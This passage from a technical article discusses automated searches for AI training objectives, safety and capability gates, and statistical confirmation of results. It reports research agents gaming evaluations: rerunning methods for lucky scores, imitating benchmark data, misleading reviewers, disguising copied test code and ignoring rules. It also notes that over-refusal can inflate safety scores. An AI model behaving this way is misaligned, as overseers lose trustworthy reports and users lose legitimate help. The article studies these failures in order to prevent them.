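Gu and colleagues then train each surviving candidate briefly from two starting points, an untrained model and a partly trained one, because some objectives speed up early learning but do worse later. The objectives they found beat the hand-designed ones in all 12 settings they tested. AutoPref has no safety screen because route planning involves no harmful requests. Its code checks couldn't replace a safety screen for a chat model.

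### Constraint, sum or geometric mean

The search also needs a rule for combining helpfulness with the safety scores. With a hard constraint, the search rejects any candidate that loses more than the margin on a safety test, then ranks the rest by helpfulness. A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. A geometric mean multiplies the improvements and takes the root, so it is high only if every score has improved.

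Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, use a geometric mean. They measure improvement on a benchmark *b* as the share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score that training has closed:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b - \text{baseline}_b}$$

If the score on any benchmark is at or below its baseline, the overall score is zero. In the example below, the baseline is a DPO comparator, a perfect score is 100, and the sum weights the three tests equally.

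| Model | Helpfulness | Harmful requests refused | Right answers kept | Average | Geometric mean of gaps closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO comparator | 50 | 90 | 70 | 70.0 | – |
| Candidate A | 70 | 80 | 72 | 74.0 | 0 |
| Candidate B | 55 | 91 | 73 | 73.0 | 0.10 |
| Candidate C | 60 | 90 | 70 | 73.3 | 0 |

The weighted sum selects Candidate A, which complies with twice as many harmful requests as DPO. With different weights, the sum would reject A, but it could still select a candidate that refuses fewer harmful requests if its gain in helpfulness were large enough.

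The geometric mean selects Candidate B, which improved slightly on every score. That suits a search meant to improve every score, but it is too strict for one meant to improve helpfulness. Candidate C is more helpful than B and none of its scores fell, yet its geometric mean is zero, the same as A's.

A hard constraint with a 3-point margin rejects A and selects C, the more helpful of the other two. This is the best of the three rules for choosing a preference objective, since the aim is more helpfulness without a loss of safety. A real gate would also have to allow for sampling error, which this example ignores.

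Some searches keep the Pareto front instead of combining the scores. The front contains every candidate that no other candidate matches or beats on all scores. In the example, it would contain A, B and C, so someone would still have to reject A.

*EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) selects this way, though it evolves small sets of add-on weights for Mistral-7B instead of loss functions. It measures helpfulness with a reward model, harmlessness with the Llama Guard classifier, and honesty with 100 TruthfulQA questions. Some resulting models scored above 0.85 on helpfulness but only 0.76 on harmlessness, while others scored above 0.95 on harmlessness and 0.72 on helpfulness.

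The version chosen for safety gave safe answers to 93.8% of adversarial prompts, compared with 88.8% for the version from a search that used a weighted sum. Llama Guard judged both the selection and this test, so the result on HarmBench, which the search had not used, is better evidence. The chosen version gave safe answers 91.2% of the time on that benchmark, compared with 86.4% for ORPO. Guo, Wu and Yiu did not test over-refusal, sycophancy or calibration, so some of the gain may come from refusing more prompts in general.

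### A search for safety, gated on capability

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues took the opposite approach to DiscoPOP's search. AI agents looked for training methods that made models safer, and a gate rejected those that damaged general ability. The study covered ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, jailbreaks, deception and concealing uncertainty.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read earlier work, described its method in a short paper before seeing any results, and submitted code that trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A monitor checked that the code used no benchmark data and no answers from a stronger model. A separate evaluator then scored the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks.

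The capability gate used 300 MMLU questions, 200 GSM8K problems and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly. It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's.

This rule is lenient. With 200 questions and accuracy near 70%, each interval extends about 6.4 points either side, so accuracy must fall by nearly 13 points before the intervals separate. An ordinary significance test on two separate sets of answers would detect a drop of about 9 points. Chen and colleagues put their gate's limit at roughly 11 to 13 points and say that it rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged. With the reported method, IFEval scores fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12.0 points on five of them, and the method passed the gate each time. A gate for preference objectives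 that applied the same rule to 200 harmful requests could miss a similar drop in refusals.

For all ten failures, the top method improved safety over the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then used that benchmark to choose one of the leading methods for further testing, so it was no longer an independent test of the chosen method. They reserved Petri audits for that test. In those audits, the chosen methods made the models safer for almost every failure and conversation length. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

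The best automated methods beat 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers worked on. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and part of the score of the best of about 150 automated methods will be due to luck.

In a further experiment on sycophancy, the training objective mattered more than the data. Agents restricted to supervised fine-tuning closed at most 6.0% of the gap, even with free choice of data. Allowing one extra term, which keeps the model's answers close to those of a frozen copy, raised this to 18.7%, and removing all restrictions raised it to 26.4%. Blank and colleagues found large effects from the data when they held the objective fixed, so both evidently matter. Each of these percentages comes from a single search on one small model.

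### One benchmark is not enough

Chen and colleagues tested whether the variety of benchmarks mattered by running a search for resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model reads) with only one benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others from the usual set, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

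They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams, each scored on only one of HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. Each team improved on its own benchmark. On the refusal benchmarks the teams had not used, the winners' average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

Refusing more requests was the easiest way to improve on HarmBench. Methods that failed an over-refusal check closed 80.1% of the gap on that benchmark, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed. In the worst case, a model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. DiscoPOP's search also selected on a single benchmark, MT-Bench, and had no over-refusal check.

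Even with several benchmarks, the highest-scoring model wasn't always the safest. For two failures, Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit methods from different parts of the leaderboard. Lower Petri scores indicate safer models.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
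| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came between the bottom of the leaderboard and the middle. With only four methods per failure, the results can't show whether progress stopped past the middle or only slowed. They suggest choosing finalists that differ from one another, since the top five may be variants of one idea and no safer than a method ranked well below them.

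### Ten failures at once

A method that fixes one failure can make another worse. Chen and colleagues therefore ran two searches that used Petri audits to score ten kinds of harm together. Twelve agents worked for a week on GLM-4-32B, and another twelve on Qwen2.5-72B.

Some kinds of harm were already rare, so a plain geometric mean would often have been zero. The score instead used the geometric mean over the harms that had improved, multiplied by the share that had improved:

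$$\frac{|I|}{10}\left(\prod_{i \in I} c_i\right)^{1/|I|}$$

*I* is the set of harms that improved, |*I*| is the number of harms in it, and *c_i* is the share of the gap closed on harm *i*. This formula has a weakness that the plain geometric mean doesn't. A method that closes 40% of the gap on nine harms and makes the tenth much worse scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, the same as if the tenth had not changed.

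The searches therefore had separate gates for a significant increase in any one kind of harm, for over-refusal, for incoherent output, and for signs that the model recognised the test. They also kept the capability tests.

Over-refusal caused most of the failures. In the 32-billion-parameter search, 73 of 340 models failed a gate, 69 of them for over-refusal. The highest-scoring model overall scored 48.02 (100 is perfect) but failed for over-refusal, and the best model that passed scored 21.61. In the larger search, 84 of 90 failures involved over-refusal.

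Both winners passed the over-refusal gate narrowly. The gate compared the lower end of each model's confidence interval with a fixed limit, and the larger winner passed by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. When a search keeps the highest-scoring model on one side of a limit, that model tends to lie close to the limit. These two may have passed only because of measurement error, so a winner needs a second test on new prompts.

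The gate for individual harms was also weak. Help with harmful tasks increased in 135 of the 340 models, but only two models in the whole search failed the gate for a significant increase in any harm. Some of the 135 increases were probably noise, but a margin rule would have required evidence that they were small.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Sonnet could change only the training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version that passed the gates, trained on about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The audit covered only the ten chosen failures, so the scores don't show that this version was nearly as safe overall as the released model.

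### How the proposers cheated

After the main searches, a monitor read the record of every attempt, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed those that looked suspicious. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Some fell into more than one category:

| Kind of cheating | Methods |
| --- | --- |
| Resubmitting the same method in the hope of a higher score | 26 |
| Building training data that imitated a benchmark | 10 |
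| Misleading the reviewer about a forbidden step | 8 |

One agent justified resubmitting by calling the score "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well; none of the 39 became a reported method.

The true number may be higher. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI monitors could find the exact commands responsible for cheating in 169 records of research agents' work. The agents cheated unprompted in 41 of the records, and the researchers used a language model to add cheating to the other 128 afterwards. The typical record had 264 commands, one of which was a cheat. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, had an F1 score of 64.88 out of 100, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower. Finding the exact command is harder than noticing that something is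 wrong, so these scores can't be used as the miss rate in the study by Chen and colleagues.

Agents with more freedom have cheated in more ways. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents ten hours and one GPU to improve a base model's score on a public benchmark. The rules forbade training on test data, but an AI judge flagged 23 runs for doing so. Claude Opus 4.6, the best-performing agent, was flagged in 12 of its 84 runs. In one case it renamed functions copied from the test, apparently to hide where they came from. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, gave up on training and submitted a finished model from the internet.

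Rules in the instructions helped but didn't prevent every violation. GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged the rule against using a paid model to write training data, then used one hours later, after several failed attempts. Rank and colleagues think the rule had dropped out of the model's working context by then.

A system that writes only a loss function has fewer opportunities, because it can't access the training data or the tests. But it can still resubmit an idea, and a duplicate is harder to spot. For example, a rescaled DPO loss like Kruzhilov's would give the same idea another chance at a lucky score.

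### Lucky passes and how to prevent them

Suppose a search produces 100 candidates whose true loss of refusals is exactly at the margin. A non-inferiority test with a 5% error rate has a 5% chance of passing each one, so about 5 will pass. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is over 99%.

A pass is therefore weaker evidence after a large search. Suppose 10 of the 100 candidates are good, the other 90 are at the margin, and the test passes good candidates 80% of the time. On average, 8 good candidates and 4.5 bad ones pass, so more than a third of the passes are bad. A second, independent test of the same size would leave 6.4 good candidates and about 0.2 bad ones.

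The second test is independent only if it uses new prompts and newly trained models. If the finalists answer the same prompts again, a candidate that passed because those prompts happened to suit it will probably pass again. Evaluators can write a large pool of prompts in advance and reserve part of it for each round of finalists.

Reruns need a limit too. If each rerun were an independent test, a candidate at the margin would have a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. The simplest rule is to allow one submission per objective, fix the number of seeds beforehand, and count the average result instead of the best. The search software can enforce this by storing each result and returning it when the same loss is submitted again. Comparing the losses' values and slopes over a range of ρ, after dividing out any constant factor, would catch many duplicates that are written differently.

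A long search may need many confirmations, and nobody knows in advance how many. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) describes a method that separates proposing changes from confirming them and spreads one error budget over the whole search. For instance, the first confirmation could have an error rate of 2.5%, the second 1.25%, with the rate halving each time. The chance of ever accepting a bad candidate then stays below 5% however long the search runs, provided that each test remains valid given everything already observed in the search.

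This protection requires larger tests. With the 3-point margin, a test at a 5% error rate needed about 600 prompts, while the third confirmation would need about 1,070 and the tenth about 2,160. The protection is worth having when each accepted candidate becomes the basis for the next, because a single false acceptance can derail the rest of such a search, as Srikanth and colleagues warn.

Hiding results from the proposing system makes the tests harder to exploit, but it also removes information that the search could use. When Chen and colleagues stopped their agents from seeing one another's results, the share of the gap closed on sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though each figure comes from one run. A reasonable compromise is to give the proposing system the helpfulness score and a pass or fail on the quick tests, and to withhold all results from the full suite and the held-out test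 until the search is over.

File permissions keep test data secret more safely than instructions do. Chen and colleagues stored the held-out data under a separate user account so that only the evaluator could read it. If developers change a candidate after seeing its held-out result, that result has influenced the new version, which therefore needs a new held-out test.

### What to do with a failed candidate

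The first step is to read a sample of the answers that caused the failure, since the grader may have misread a new style of refusal. If the failure is real, the pattern of results suggests what to do next:

| Result | Next step |
| --- | --- |
| The loss disappears at the same KL divergence as DPO | Lower the learning rate or stop training earlier |
| The loss remains at equal KL on every dataset and checkpoint | Change the formula or drop the candidate |
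| DPO shows the same loss from the starting model | Change the preference data before blaming the objective |
| Refusals of harmful and harmless requests both rise | Treat it as over-refusal, whatever the safety score |
| The measured loss is small but the interval extends past the margin | Run the one extension planned in advance, if there is one |

A change to an objective's formula or settings makes it a new candidate, which goes back to the first stage, takes the full suite with new prompts and seeds, and uses up part of the error budget. Otherwise, an objective could be adjusted slightly and resubmitted until some version passed. Developers can also limit the number of repairs, say to two per objective, because an automated search can usually produce a new idea with less compute than another full comparison would take.

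The search shouldn't build on a failed version, however helpful it is, until a repaired one passes. Li and colleagues followed this rule in a search where an AI agent wrote benchmarks and harder ones scored better. In one run, the fifth version was the hardest so far, but a reviewing model marked its tasks as infeasible. The search went back to the third version, and by the eighth version it had produced a benchmark that was harder than the fifth and passed every check.

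Failed models are also worth keeping as positive controls. If preference training lowered a model's refusal rate by 5 points, and tests on a large set of new prompts confirmed the loss, that model is a more realistic control than one deliberately trained to misbehave.
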